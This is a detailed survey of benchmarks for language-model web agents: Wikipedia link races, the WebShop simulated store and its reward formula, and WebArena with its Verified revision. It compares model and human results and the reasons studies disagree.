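Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 18 games each, half won and half lost, to see how strong models lose. Both models usually began by heading for a hub, as people do. Gemini described this strategy in 72% of its games and Claude in 94%. Both also guessed which pages they might find several clicks ahead.

The models got into trouble when their plan failed. In one hard game, the target was Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian state of Haryana. Gemini 3 reached the right area within seven steps and correctly identified the village's district and subdistrict. But neither the page for the subdistrict, Bawal, nor the page for the district's main town, Rewari, linked to the village. Gemini moved back and forth between the two for almost all of the remaining 23 steps, each time reasoning that the other page was the most likely to list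 local villages. In the same game, Claude got stuck on the page for Beri, which had only two links, one to Beri and one to Berry, the fruit. Claude chose Beri three times before it detected the loop and tried the fruit.

In nearly all such cases the models noted that they had been there before. Part of the cause may be the prompt, which lists the pages visited but not the reasoning behind earlier choices. A model that returns to a page has to choose its next move again from much the same information, and often makes the same choice.

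Ziomek and colleagues then checked all the games for loops, counting a loop whenever the model visited a page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of games with a loop that the model still wins. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and recovered in 62% of those. On hard games, it looped in 86% and recovered in only 10% of those. It won every hard game in which it didn't loop, so its overall success rate on hard games was about 23%.

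Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games. The paper gives its recovery rate as 1% in the main text and 12% in an appendix, but only 12% is consistent with its reported success rate of 18%. If Claude won every game without a loop and recovered in 12% of the others, it would have won about 19% of games. With a recovery rate of 1%, it could have won at most 9%.

Models that loop equally often can recover at different rates. Kimi K2 and Llama 3 70B each looped in 73% of medium games, but Kimi recovered in 29% of those games and Llama in 17%.

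Across models and difficulty levels, success was about one point lower for each additional point of loop frequency. Ziomek and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that models are bad at changing their plans, but some of this relationship follows from how loops are defined. A game that ran to the limit without a loop would have to visit 31 different pages, so a lost model will almost always repeat a page. Returning to a hub after a wrong turn also counts as a loop, though it is often sensible and people do it too. Loops may therefore result from being lost as much as they cause failure.

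Banning repeated pages stops a model from going in circles, but it can still wander. The ban let the title-matching program of Ebrahimi and colleagues win every game, but the program was allowed 5,000 hops. Most of the language models that Hickey and colleagues tested under the same ban still lost mainly by running out of steps, although they had 100.

### Are the models better than people?

Ziomek and colleagues compared Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the players of The WikiGame Daily, a website that publishes a daily game and statistics about how people did. The three models won all of the games, while people won 98.5%. On average, people took at least one more unnecessary step than any of the models.

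Hickey and colleagues, working at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reported nearly the opposite in October 2026. They drew 10,000 random pairs of connected articles from English Wikipedia. Expensive models played only a sample, which for GPT-4o was 100 games. Nine people played 109 games, with ten minutes for each, and reported their own results. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest success rate of any model, about the same as the human one. No model did significantly better than people, and people needed fewer steps. These are some of the other results:

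| Player | Type | Success rate | Extra steps in games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Language model | 71% | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, 70B version | Reasoning model | 64% | 21.4 |
| E5-Small | Embedding model | 53% | 35.5 |
| AllMPNetBase | Embedding model | 50% | 33.0 |
| TF-IDF | Word comparison | 47% | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language model | 47% | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model | 36% | 26.5 |
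| Llama 3.1 70B | Language model | 8% | 41.6 |

With about 100 games on each side, a model's win rate would have to be about 12 percentage points higher than people's for the difference to be clear. The result is consistent with a modest advantage for either the model or people.

#### Why the two studies disagree

Hickey and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the games. People almost never lost the games in LLM-WikiRace's comparison, so those games must have been easy. This explains part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models and rules.

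Although the Turing Institute study is newer, its models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and the 70B version of R1) are at least a generation behind Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It is unclear how the newer models would do on the 10,000 random pairs.

The rules in LLM-WikiRace also favoured the models, which chose from a trimmed list of links while people saw every link. Hickey and colleagues gave their models much longer lists and did not let them go back to earlier pages. They cite earlier work in which programs performed closer to people's level once the programs could go back.

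The set-up can matter more than the choice of model. Llama 3 70B won 84.5% of the easy games and 39.3% of the medium ones in LLM-WikiRace, but a similar version won only 8% in the Turing Institute study. That study's random pairs were probably harder than the easy games, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. In LLM-WikiRace the model only has to reply with a number, while Hickey and colleagues required it to copy a title exactly from a long list, in a fixed format. Their copy of the model also took up 40 gigabytes, or less than five bits for each of its 70 billion parameters, so it was compressed and may have lost some ability. They found it strange that the 8B version did slightly better than the 70B one and suggest that the smaller models' training was flawed, but the set-up seems a likelier cause.

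#### Harder games for people

A third study helps to test the explanation that the games were too easy. Margiotta, Croce and Basili, in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia Graph Navigation* (2025), collected about 4,000 games from another website where people play, together with the share of players who finished each one. They sorted the games into groups by that share and took the 30 most-played games from each of four groups. Here are the results for people and for GPT-4.1, the strongest model they tested, when it could see the links on each page:

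| Players who finished | Success, people | Success, GPT-4.1 | Steps, people | Steps, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75% | 56.7% | 100% | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 25 to 50% | 34.4% | 90% | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 to 25% | 14.8% | 90% | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| None | 0% | 80% | none finished | 7.1 |

(The text of the study credits GPT-4.1 with a perfect score even on the hardest games, but its detailed results give 80%.)

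GPT-4.1 took fewer steps than people in games that most people lost. The averages cover only finished games, which should make people look more efficient than they are, since those who finish a hard game are probably the better players. So games being easy for people can't fully explain the model's efficiency.

Distance and obscurity are a more likely explanation. GPT-4.1 needed only three to seven steps, so even the games that nobody finished must have had fairly short routes. Random pairs often have longer routes or more obscure targets. One target in the Turing Institute study was *Gaurotes pictiventris*, a beetle species with only two links to its page. GPT-4o mini won 97% of the games in the first row of the table above and half of those in the last row, but only 36% of the games with random pairs.

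#### How people and models use their steps

Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may explain some of the human efficiency. A model can win on its ninetieth step, which raises its average number of steps per win. A person would probably run out of time first, and the game would count as a loss and drop out of the average.

They therefore looked at how the extra steps were distributed as well. Suppose a player has to find *n* links in the right order, and each move finds the next one with probability *p*, while a wrong move neither helps nor hurts. The chance of making exactly *x* extra moves is then

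Pr(*x*) = C(*x* + *n* − 1, *x*) × (1 − *p*)ˣ × *p*ⁿ

where C counts the ways of arranging the wrong moves among the right ones. This is called a negative binomial distribution. For the eight models they fitted, *n* came out at about 1, as if there were only one difficult link to find and every move had the same chance of finding it. For people, *n* was about 3. When they treated human games more than ten steps above the shortest path as unknown, to reduce the effect of the time limit, the estimate was 4.45, give or take 2.15, and a value of 1 fitted significantly worse.

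This suggests that people make progress in stages, while a model wanders until it finds the right part of the encyclopedia by chance and then finishes quickly. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from nine people and relies on the assumption that a wrong move never sets the player back, which is clearly false on a graph with one-way links. Adding easy games to hard ones also lowers the estimate of *n*, whoever is playing.

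### Memorized links or planning?

Language models have almost certainly read Wikipedia in training, so a model could win by remembering its links. Margiotta and colleagues tested this by hiding the links. In this test, which they call blind navigation, the model gets the two titles and has to write out the whole route at once, using only links that exist. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 57% of the games in the easiest group, the same rate as people who could see the links. It succeeded in 20% of the games in the next group and in 3%, or one game out of 30, in each of the two hardest groups.

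Most failed routes used real pages joined by links that don't exist. At least one such link appeared in 43% of GPT-4.1's routes in the easiest group and in more than 90% in the two hardest. Invented pages were much rarer. Asking the model to explain each step first made little difference. GPT-4.1 can therefore recall or guess many of Wikipedia's links, but not enough to plan a long route from memory. Some of the invented links would make sense, such as one between two closely related subjects that no editor has connected, but they still count as errors.

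Seeing the links raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3% to 80% in the hardest group of games. Llama 3.1 8B won 27% of the easiest games with or without the links. In most of its games, it named a link that wasn't on the list it was given, so it could not use the list.

Citation graphs give another way to separate memory from skill, since a model is less likely to know which physics papers cite which. GPT-4o did almost as well on them as on Wikipedia, but other models did not. The 70B version of R1 fell from 64% on English Wikipedia to between 40% and 45% on physics, medicine and biology, and Llama 405B fell from 47% to between 28% and 34%. The drop can't all be due to the models remembering fewer links, because these fields also have fewer links per paper and longer, more technical titles.

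#### Does a plan beat similarity?

Planning should be visible when a model takes a link that doesn't look close to the target because it expects something useful beyond it. In an example from Hickey and colleagues, the start was Magic star, a figure in mathematics, and the target was the Choir of St George's Chapel, Windsor Castle, five steps away by the shortest route. GPT-4o went to Star polygon, then Religion, then Religious music and Anglican church music, and arrived in ten steps. Neither E5-Small nor TF-IDF rated Religion as any closer to the target than Magic star. E5-Small went through a mathematical journal, the English language, a series of Oxfordshire villages and Ascot Racecourse, and needed 41 steps. TF-IDF needed only 12, mainly because it came across Dublin Castle and its chapel early on.

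GPT-4o made a mistake at the eighth step, going to another page first although the target was in the list of links. But a person might also choose Religion, whereas a program that always takes the link most similar to the target would not.

In the beetle game, no embedding model reached the target within 100 steps, while GPT-4o reached it in 13. After a detour through dermatitis and bacteria, GPT-4o followed the biological classification of animals from zoology to entomology, beetles, longhorn beetles, the subfamily, the genus and the species. This route depends more on knowledge of biology than on memory of any particular link.

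Heading for hubs is not enough by itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave their title-matching program a crude version of the human strategy. For the first three hops, it moved to whichever linked page lay on the most shortest paths between other pages, and after that it matched titles. It won five games out of ten, whereas title matching from the start won all ten. The hubs often led away from the target, and the program could not recover before it ran out of hops. A model that says it is looking for a hub has to choose one that leads towards the target, and reading its stated strategy doesn't show whether it can. (What Ebrahimi and colleagues call an LLM is this title-matching program, so their perfect score says nothing about models that write out their reasoning.)

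A benchmark that records only whether the model reached the target can't distinguish a good plan from a lucky guess. *Constrained Wikigame* (2026) addresses this by adding a rule about the categories of the pages on the route. Such a rule might forbid pages about countries, which would rule out the move from Pierrefitte-sur-Aire to France that both Gemini and Claude made. The model then can't use a shortest path it remembers if that path breaks the rule. It must also explain at each step why its choice satisfies the rule, and the benchmark scores that reasoning separately from success, broken rules and route length. A model that reaches the target with bad arguments would do well on LLM-WikiRace but get a low reasoning score on this benchmark.

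## WebShop: searching, choosing and buying

In all the tests described so far, an agent can only follow the links on its current page, which Yao and colleagues saw as a limitation of WikiNav. In WebShop, the agent can also type a search query. With the right words it can open almost any product in the shop in two moves, so the hard part is finding those words and then recognising a suitable product.

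### The shop and its pages

Yao and colleagues collected 1,181,436 products from Amazon in five categories: fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. The average product has 263 words of text, and some have options, such as a size or colour, that the buyer must select.

Products also have attributes, short phrases such as "waterproof" or "soft sole" that the scoring program uses and the agent cannot see. To find them, Yao and colleagues scored pairs of neighbouring words in the product texts by TF-IDF, the measure that WebNav uses to choose queries. They read the top 200 pairs in each category and removed those that made no sense alone, like "oz ml", or were too vague, like "hair color". That left 670 attributes, with an average of about three per product.

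Paid workers then wrote 12,087 requests. To write each one, a worker looked at a product's title, attributes and options, and worded the request so that it would lead an assistant to that product without copying its title. The requests average 16 words. WebShop adds a price limit somewhat above the product's real price.

The shop's search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query. It always returns the same 50 products for the same query, ten to a page, so trials are repeatable. There are four types of page:

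| Page | What the agent can do | Where this leads |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Type a query | Results |
| Results | Click a product's title | Item |
| Results | Go to the next or previous ten products | Results |
| Item | Choose an option | Item, with the option selected |
| Item | Open the description or overview | Item detail |
| Item | Buy | The trial ends |
| Item detail | Go back to the product | Item |
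| Any page except search | Go back to search | Search |

The agent can type only on the search page, and on all other pages it can only click. Buying works like WikiNav's stop action, because it ends the trial and determines which product is scored.

One request was for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. A human shopper searched with the measurements written in words, opened a product, and went back. Sellers tend to write sizes with symbols, so the shopper then tried "66 x 66 blackout shades", found a product with the right size and colour options, and bought it on the eighth move for the full reward of 1. A trained agent typed in most of the request but got one measurement wrong, then opened a product and bought it without choosing any options, for a reward of 0.2.

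### What a search box does to a link graph

A program can list every page and link in WikiNav and work out the distance between any two pages. It can list WebShop's product pages too, but these don't link to one another. An agent moves between them through results pages, which the shop creates only when someone types a query. The product texts use about 224,000 different words, excluding the rarest. That allows nearly two quadrillion queries of three different words, and agents can type longer ones. Yao and colleagues call the search space infinite.

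Hop count therefore doesn't measure difficulty in WebShop. The shortest successful trial takes one move to search, one to open the product, one for each option and one to buy. The black-and-blue sneakers in the request quoted earlier take four moves. The most obscure shoe in the shop would also take four if it had one option to choose, whereas an obscure Wikipedia page can be eight hops away. An agent that has opened the wrong product can go back to search, type a new query and open another product in three moves, or seven if the new product is on the last page of results.

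In WebShop, a program that knows the target product can reach it by a short route. *SERO* (2026), a study of how to train agents, uses a scripted helper that has the target's identity and required options. The helper tries a prepared query, then the product's full name, then the first eight words of the name, and when it finds the product it selects the options and buys. Yao and colleagues note that a search for a product's name almost always puts that product first. In LLM-WikiRace, the agent knows the target's title from the start but still has to find a way there.

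WebShop gives its agents a description of a product instead of its name, and the description is a poor search query. When Yao and colleagues typed whole requests into the search box, the described product was among the first ten results nearly a third of the time, and more than half the time it was not among the 50 results.

### Scoring a purchase

WebShop scores the product that the agent buys:

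reward = type factor × (matching attributes + matching options + price) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The price term is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The sneaker request has four parts: the attributes "waterproof" (good in the rain) and "soft sole" (puffy soles), the option black and blue, and a price under 90 dollars. A pair that meets all four earns 1, and a pair without the soft sole earns 0.75. An agent that finds the right pair but doesn't select the colour also earns 0.75.

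The type factor lowers the reward for a product of the wrong kind. Butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and available in packs of two, so the fraction alone could give full marks to an agent that bought butter when it was told to buy plant-based meat. WebShop compares the chosen product with the target by the nouns in their titles and by their categories. The factor is 0 if the titles have no nouns in common and 0.1 if they have very few. The published formula gives 0.5 to products whose titles and categories match well and 1 to some worse matches. This is presumably a misprint, and 0.5 was probably meant for the worse matches.

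One human shopper earned a reward of only 0.03. The request was for a lead-free birthday cake candle in a jar for under 50 dollars, and the shopper searched once and bought a birthday candle. A product gets this reward if it meets one of the three parts of a request and has a type factor of 0.1.

Yao and colleagues report a task score, which is the average reward times 100, and a success rate, which is the share of trials with a reward of exactly 1. Buying sneakers in the right colour but without the requested soft sole therefore adds to the task score, though the trial counts as a failure in the success rate.

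The agent doesn't have to buy the product that the worker was looking at when writing the request. If the request is for a red shirt, any red shirt within the price limit can earn the full reward of 1. An experiment with a "choice oracle" shows that this happens often. The oracle is a program that has access to the hidden attributes and tries every product and combination of options in the search results. With the whole request as the search query, it earned full reward in 85.4% of the test tasks. The described product is missing from such results more than half the time, so the oracle must have succeeded with a different product in at least about a third of the tasks.

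The automatic reward is stricter than a person would be. Yao and colleagues rescored 200 human trials by hand and gave credit for synonyms, so that "easy carry" in a product's text counted as "lightweight". The average score rose from 74.9 to 76.3 for ordinary workers and from 81.5 to 89.9 for the best workers. Some of the best workers' recorded failures were therefore good purchases.

### The agents of 2022

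Yao and colleagues' simplest program enters the whole request as its search and buys the first result. It never selects an option, so it can succeed only on requests that don't ask for one. Their trained agents combined two language models, one that learned to write queries from 1,421 searches by people and another that learned which button to press from 9,558 human choices. A further version was also trained in the shop by reinforcement learning.

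Yao and colleagues tested these programs on 500 requests in WebShop. They also ran them on the live Amazon and eBay sites with 100 requests each and no further training.

| Buyer | Task score, WebShop | Success, WebShop | Success, Amazon | Success, eBay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Trained on human examples | 59.9 | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
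| Average workers | 75.5 | 50.0% | 65% | 40% |
| Expert workers | 82.1 | 59.6% | not reported | not reported |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning had the highest task score of any program, but it explored less, visiting 4.5 pages per trial on average, compared with 9.4 before this training and 11.3 for the experts. It matched 39% of the requested options, while the experts matched 74%.

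The choice oracle shows that the agents lost most of their successes in choosing. With the same query, the first-result program succeeds 9.6% of the time and the oracle 85.4%. Using the experts' final queries raised the oracle's success rate only to 87.8%. But the oracle may try hundreds or thousands of combinations per request and can see the reward for each, so its success rate is a ceiling that no real shopper could expect to reach. It also doesn't show that searching is easy for an agent that opens only one or two products, because such an agent needs a good match near the top of the list.

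The trained agents did about as well on the live sites as in WebShop, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that the skill transfers. They clearly outperformed the first-result program on eBay. On Amazon, the agent trained with reinforcement learning had a clearly higher task score than the program, 65.9 against 45.8, but its success rate was only six points higher over 100 requests, which could be chance. Amazon's search engine probably helped the first-result program, which succeeded twice as often there as in WebShop. Yao and colleagues scored the live purchases by hand, so those scores may be slightly generous. People took 815 seconds per request on Amazon, compared with less than eight for the agents.

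### Language models in a smaller shop

By 2025, general language models had caught up with the human experts on WebShop's own scoring. In *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025), another program rewrites each page before the agent reads it. Four agents succeeded on 50.6%, 59.6%, 59.8% and 62.8% of 500 test tasks. The study describes these results as better than those of human experts, but only two of the agents beat the experts' 59.6%, one of them by a single task. Since the automatic reward gives the experts lower scores than they deserve, it is doubtful whether even the best agent shopped better than they did.

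*HarnessX* (2026) tested newer models on 100 WebShop tasks. Over several rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the prompts, tools and control code around each model, but not the model itself. The share of tasks solved rose from 60% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 55% to 73% for GPT-5.4, and from 36% to 49% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. A task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, and the higher figures come from the best round on the same 100 tasks that guided the rewriting, so they are optimistic estimates of how the models would do on new requests.

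Training studies report much higher scores, but usually in a much smaller shop. The software that Yao and colleagues released loads only 1,000 products by default, and many later researchers have kept that size. A search there returns one in every 20 products, compared with about one in 24,000 in the full shop.

| Source | Agent | Products | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Agent with the best task score in 2022 | 1.18 million | 28.7% |
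| *Repairs for Whom?* | Two small open models, not trained on WebShop | 100,000 | 22% and 23% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 35.9% |
| *From History to State* | 8B model trained on WebShop | 1,000 | 76.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B model trained on WebShop | 1,000 | 85.2% |

The second row comes from *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to rescue failed agents, and covers only 60 trial runs per model. The last two rows come from *From History to State* (2026) and *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The sources differ in their requests as well as in catalogue size. *Repairs for Whom?* used requests written by people, whereas Chen and colleagues used requests generated by a program, which probably stay closer to the shop's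 own wording.

The step budget also affects scores. Chen and colleagues allow 15 moves, but *Repairs for Whom?* raised the limit to 25 after a Llama model ran out of moves in 80% of its trials at 15. None of these scores is directly comparable with the 2022 results, and a trained model's 85.2% is not evidence that it would beat the experts' 59.6% in the full shop.

### A place to train agents

WebShop suits training because it runs on the researcher's own computer, rewards every purchase automatically, and always leads to the same page after the same moves. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen models on WebShop for 150 rounds, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per round. This made 19,200 attempts in total, compared with about 1,000 human demonstrations in 2022. A perfect purchase earned 10 and anything less earned 0, so the training did not use WebShop's partial credit. Success rose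 from 7.8% to 85.2% for the 7B model and from 5.2% to 79.7% for a smaller one.

When the reward comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares moves that different attempts made from the same page, and scores each by how its own attempt turned out. Chen and colleagues found a case in which this goes wrong. The request was for the colour Zest and the size 5X, and the agent had selected only the colour. One attempt then selected 5X but failed later, while another clicked Zest again and went on to succeed, so the 2025 method favoured the useless click. Chen and colleagues' method also considers the outcomes of other attempts that made the same move, and it scored 5X higher. It raised the 7B model's success rate from 78.4% to 85.2%.

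Some researchers use WebShop to produce training examples instead. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) ran two small models on 1,920 tasks and kept only the trials with full reward, 497 from one model and 567 from the other.

Scores from this kind of training are hard to interpret because some of the gain could come from familiarity with a small set of products. In a sample run, the released software creates 6,910 requests for its 1,000 products, or about seven per product. Chen and colleagues set aside 500 requests for testing and train on the rest, so a test request may well be for a product that the model has already bought in training with different options.

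Results for the same method also vary from paper to paper. With GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the 1.5B Qwen model reached 56.8% in the 2025 paper, but Chen and colleagues report 71.4%. That difference of about 15 points is more than twice the improvement they report for their own method.

### What the score leaves out

The reward covers only what is in the shop's data. According to *ShopSimulator* (2026), a later shopping test that follows WebShop's scoring code, the scoring program accepts near matches in spelling and checks the product's title and description for any attribute missing from its hidden list. But if a shoe is waterproof and neither its hidden list nor its text contains that word or one spelled like it, the agent loses the point. Similarly, "easy carry" does not match "lightweight".

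Product images don't count toward a match either. Yao and colleagues told human shoppers that socks that look blue in the photograph are not a match unless the text also describes them as blue. Removing the images barely changed their agent's task score, from 60.6 to 60.3. Any price under the limit also earns the same credit. Some requests contain odd options such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", which an agent can use to find the product while ignoring the rest of the request.

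WebShop also has only one shop and one kind of task, whereas *WebMall* (2025) has four shops and requires agents to compare offers between them. A forum or a project-management site would need different actions.

Buying in WebShop doesn't change anything in the shop. The agent never fills a basket, enters an address or cancels an order, and the trial ends when it presses the buy button. Even in the test on Amazon and eBay, the agent only searched and opened pages on the real sites, while the researchers' own software recorded its choice of options and its purchase. Some of WebArena's tasks do change a site's data.

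## WebArena: changing the state of a working website

Unlike a purchase in WebShop, an order in WebArena goes into the shop's database. A deleted review is gone for every later visitor, and a new forum post stays up until someone removes it. These changes persist because Zhou and colleagues ran the software behind real websites instead of writing a simulation. This makes the tasks closer to ordinary work on the web, but a page no longer shows all of the agent's progress.

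### Six websites on one's own computer

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to include by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Shopping, forums, software projects and managing a site's content stood out. They set up one site for each and added a map and a copy of Wikipedia.

| Site | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit | 127,390 posts in 95 forums |
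| Software projects | GitLab | 300 code repositories |
| Store administration | Magento's pages for shop owners | Magento's sample store |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
| Wikipedia | Kiwix, a program for offline reading | English Wikipedia, May 2023 |

The agent starts each task logged in as a user with an existing history. The shop's customer has placed more than 35 orders in two years, so when a task asks when "I" last bought shampoo, the answer is in that customer's order history. A model can't recall this answer from training, although it might recall a link between two Wikipedia articles.

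Each site runs in a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with its data. To reset a site, a researcher deletes the container and starts a new one from the original copy, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that many tasks only read data, so a reset isn't necessary after every task.

### What the agent sees and does

At each step the agent gets the address of the current page, a list of open tabs and the content of the current tab. The content can be the page's HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a shorter outline that lists each visible element with its role and text. In one example, the tree lists an "Add to Cart" button with the number 1757, and the agent presses it by writing "click" and that number. An agent that works from screenshots can give coordinates instead.

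The agent can also type, scroll, press keys, hover over an element, open and switch tabs, and go back or forward. It ends the trial with a stop action, which includes the answer if the task asks for one.

The agent can also go straight to any address. For example, an agent that knows how GitLab forms addresses can open a list of its merge requests (proposed changes to code) in one move. Most of the sites also have a search box, so hop count is a poor guide to difficulty, as it is in WebShop.

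### One page, several site states

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes three open models trained to operate computers, gives an example of an agent's task in the store administration. The agent had to disable the Karmen yoga pants because of quality problems. It searched for the full phrase and found nothing, so it shortened the search to "Karmen" and opened the right product. It then turned off a switch labelled "Enable Product" and pressed Save.

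These are the stages of the task, with the product's status in the shop's database beside what the agent can see:

| Moment | Switch on the product page | Product in the database | Right next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the product | On | Enabled | Turn the switch off |
| It has turned the switch off | Off | Enabled | Press Save |
| It has saved | Off | Disabled | Stop |

The switch is off in both of the last two rows, but customers can still buy the trousers in one of them. Suppose the agent now goes to the administration's front page, which shows recent best-sellers. That page looks the same whether or not the agent pressed Save, so the agent can't tell from it alone whether it has saved and should stop, or hasn't and should go back to the product.

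In a link-following task, the page does describe the state of the site, because following links doesn't change the site. On the eight-page site from earlier sections, the Astronomy page has the same text and links however the agent reached it and however many moves the agent has left, and the link to Copernicus always leads to the same page.

Zhou and colleagues' definition of WebArena allows for the difference. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O* and a transition function *T*:

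*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The state *s*ₜ includes everything the websites have stored, while the agent gets only an observation *o*ₜ, which is roughly what a browser window would show. An action always has the same result in a given state, but it can have different results on pages that look the same, because two states can produce the same observation.

The number of states also grows much faster than the number of pages. If a site has 8 pages and 10 settings that can each be on or off, it has 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 combinations of page and settings. Ziomek and colleagues listed all the states for Wikipedia and computed the shortest path between them, but nobody could do this for a real shop, which has thousands of products with several settings each.

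Mistakes are also more serious in WebArena. A wrong click in WikiNav wastes a hop or two, but an agent that deletes the wrong review from a WebArena site can't restore it with the browser's back button. Unless someone resets the site, the review will still be missing when the next task starts, and if that task asks how many reviews the product has, the recorded answer will be wrong.

### Three kinds of task and their checks

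Each WebArena task is a written request, which Zhou and colleagues call an intent. They divide the intents into information seeking, site navigation, and content and configuration, and check them in different ways:

| Kind | Request | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is exactly "Samantha Jones" |
| Information seeking | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The answer contains both |
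| Information seeking | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges that the answer gives the right time for each |
| Site navigation | Open the merge requests assigned to me | The final address is that of the right list |
| Content and configuration | Post a question about needing a car in New York | The latest post is in the New York forum and contains the right phrase |

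Information-seeking tasks are scored only on the agent's answer. The strictest check requires an exact match. A looser one requires only that the answer contain the right text, so an agent that listed every customer in the shop would pass it. Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge when a correct answer can take many forms, such as "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes". Its judgments matched theirs in 39 of the 40 cases they checked by hand.

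Among WebArena's tasks, site navigation is the closest to link-following, since the agent succeeds by reaching the right page. But the agent may use search boxes, filters and typed addresses to get there, and some of the pages exist only as the result of a search or filter.

For content and configuration tasks, a short program finds the data that should have changed, for example by querying the database or opening the relevant page, and checks it for the right content. Zhou and colleagues contrast this functional check with benchmarks that compare the agent's actions with a recorded example, and so would fail an agent that completed the task another way.

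However, a functional check covers only what its author thought to test. In the forum example, the program reads the latest post, so an agent would pass even if it had posted the question twice or deleted somebody else's post.

Some requests are impossible. For example, one asks for the shop's telephone number, which isn't on the site, so the right response is "N/A". The published success rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible. Each of the other tasks scores 1 if the result is right and 0 if it isn't, whereas WebShop gives partial credit.

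### Difficulty comes from the wording of the task

WebArena has no equivalent of N_h or shortest path length for making tasks harder by a known amount. Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates and filled in the blanks to produce the 812 tasks. One template is a request to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with blanks for the names of the sites. Zhou and colleagues wanted requests that would take more than one or two actions, and they added constraints to make the requests less ordinary.

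Tasks from the same template can differ greatly in difficulty. For "Fork metaseq", the agent has to make its own copy of one code repository. For "Fork all repos from Facebook", it has to find and copy every repository that belongs to Facebook. A much simpler GitLab task only requires the agent to open the user's to-do page, which is one click away in a menu.

Only a close reading or a trial with agents shows how hard a task is. Tasks from one template are also not independent tests. An agent that can't find the sales report in the store administration, for example, will probably fail every task that needs it. A score out of 812 is therefore less precise than it would be if the tasks were independent.

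### Scores in 2023

The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4 and solved 14.41% of the tasks, or 117 of 812. It read the accessibility tree, reasoned in writing before each action and had at most 30 steps.

This score depended on one sentence in the prompt, which told GPT-4 to stop if it thought a task was impossible. With the sentence, GPT-4 recognized 28 of the 36 impossible tasks, compared with 16 without it. But it also gave up on more than half of the possible tasks, and the number of those it solved fell from 101 to 67. Its overall score with the sentence was 11.70%.

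Five computer science students attempted 170 tasks, one from each of 170 templates, and solved 78.24% of them, taking 110 seconds per task on average. Their test therefore differed slightly from GPT-4's. About half of their failures came from misreading the request (for example, giving a journey's distance instead of its duration), giving only part of the answer, or completing only part of the task.

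GPT-4 often made different kinds of mistakes. When asked for the best-selling product of 2022, it read the list on the administration's front page, which covers recent purchases, instead of running the report for that year. In another trial, it repeatedly typed "DMV area" into a search box until it ran out of steps, although the page showed that the text was already there.

### WebArena Verified

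Faulty checks caused some of the recorded failures. In 2025, *WebArena Verified* reported an audit of all 812 tasks, in which researchers reworded unclear requests and repaired checks that didn't match them. For the one agent they tested, the repairs cut false negatives (tasks that the agent completed but the check marked as failures) by about 11%. The reduction could differ for other agents because it depends on how they phrase their answers.

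The software company ServiceNow maintains the new version. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has exactly one check of the agent's response and may also have checks of the traffic between the browser and the website. In the response, the agent must state what kind of work it did (retrieving data, navigating or changing something), whether it succeeded, and any data it found.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. An agent may write "Jan" for one month and "March" for another, and the scoring program converts both to a standard form before comparing them with the right answer. No language model judges the wording, so the same response always gets the same score.

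The repairs also remove some false positives. In the original WebArena, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass by just opening the right page, because the program checked only the page. That agent now fails, because it has to report the data and describe its work as retrieval.

For tasks that change a site, the program looks for the request that the browser sent to the server. In the yoga pants example, it found a request to save product 1819. Researchers can record this traffic and rescore old trials without running the websites.

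This check is more likely than a database check to fail an agent that completes a task in an unusual way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent system called Baya, which can create a forum post without sending the browser request that the check requires. Baya would then fail even though the post exists. The researchers therefore kept the new version's reworded task instructions but returned to the original checks of the result.

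Even the number of tasks can vary. *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 tasks and excluded 23 because its team could not download the Wikipedia copy.

### Scores in 2026

The strongest agents now solve about 70% of WebArena Verified. OpenAI reported 65.4% for GPT-5.2 and 67.3% for GPT-5.4 when it released the latter in 2026, using both page structure and screenshots. In November 2026, *NorthCUA Technical Report* compared its models with many others, some of which its team tested itself:

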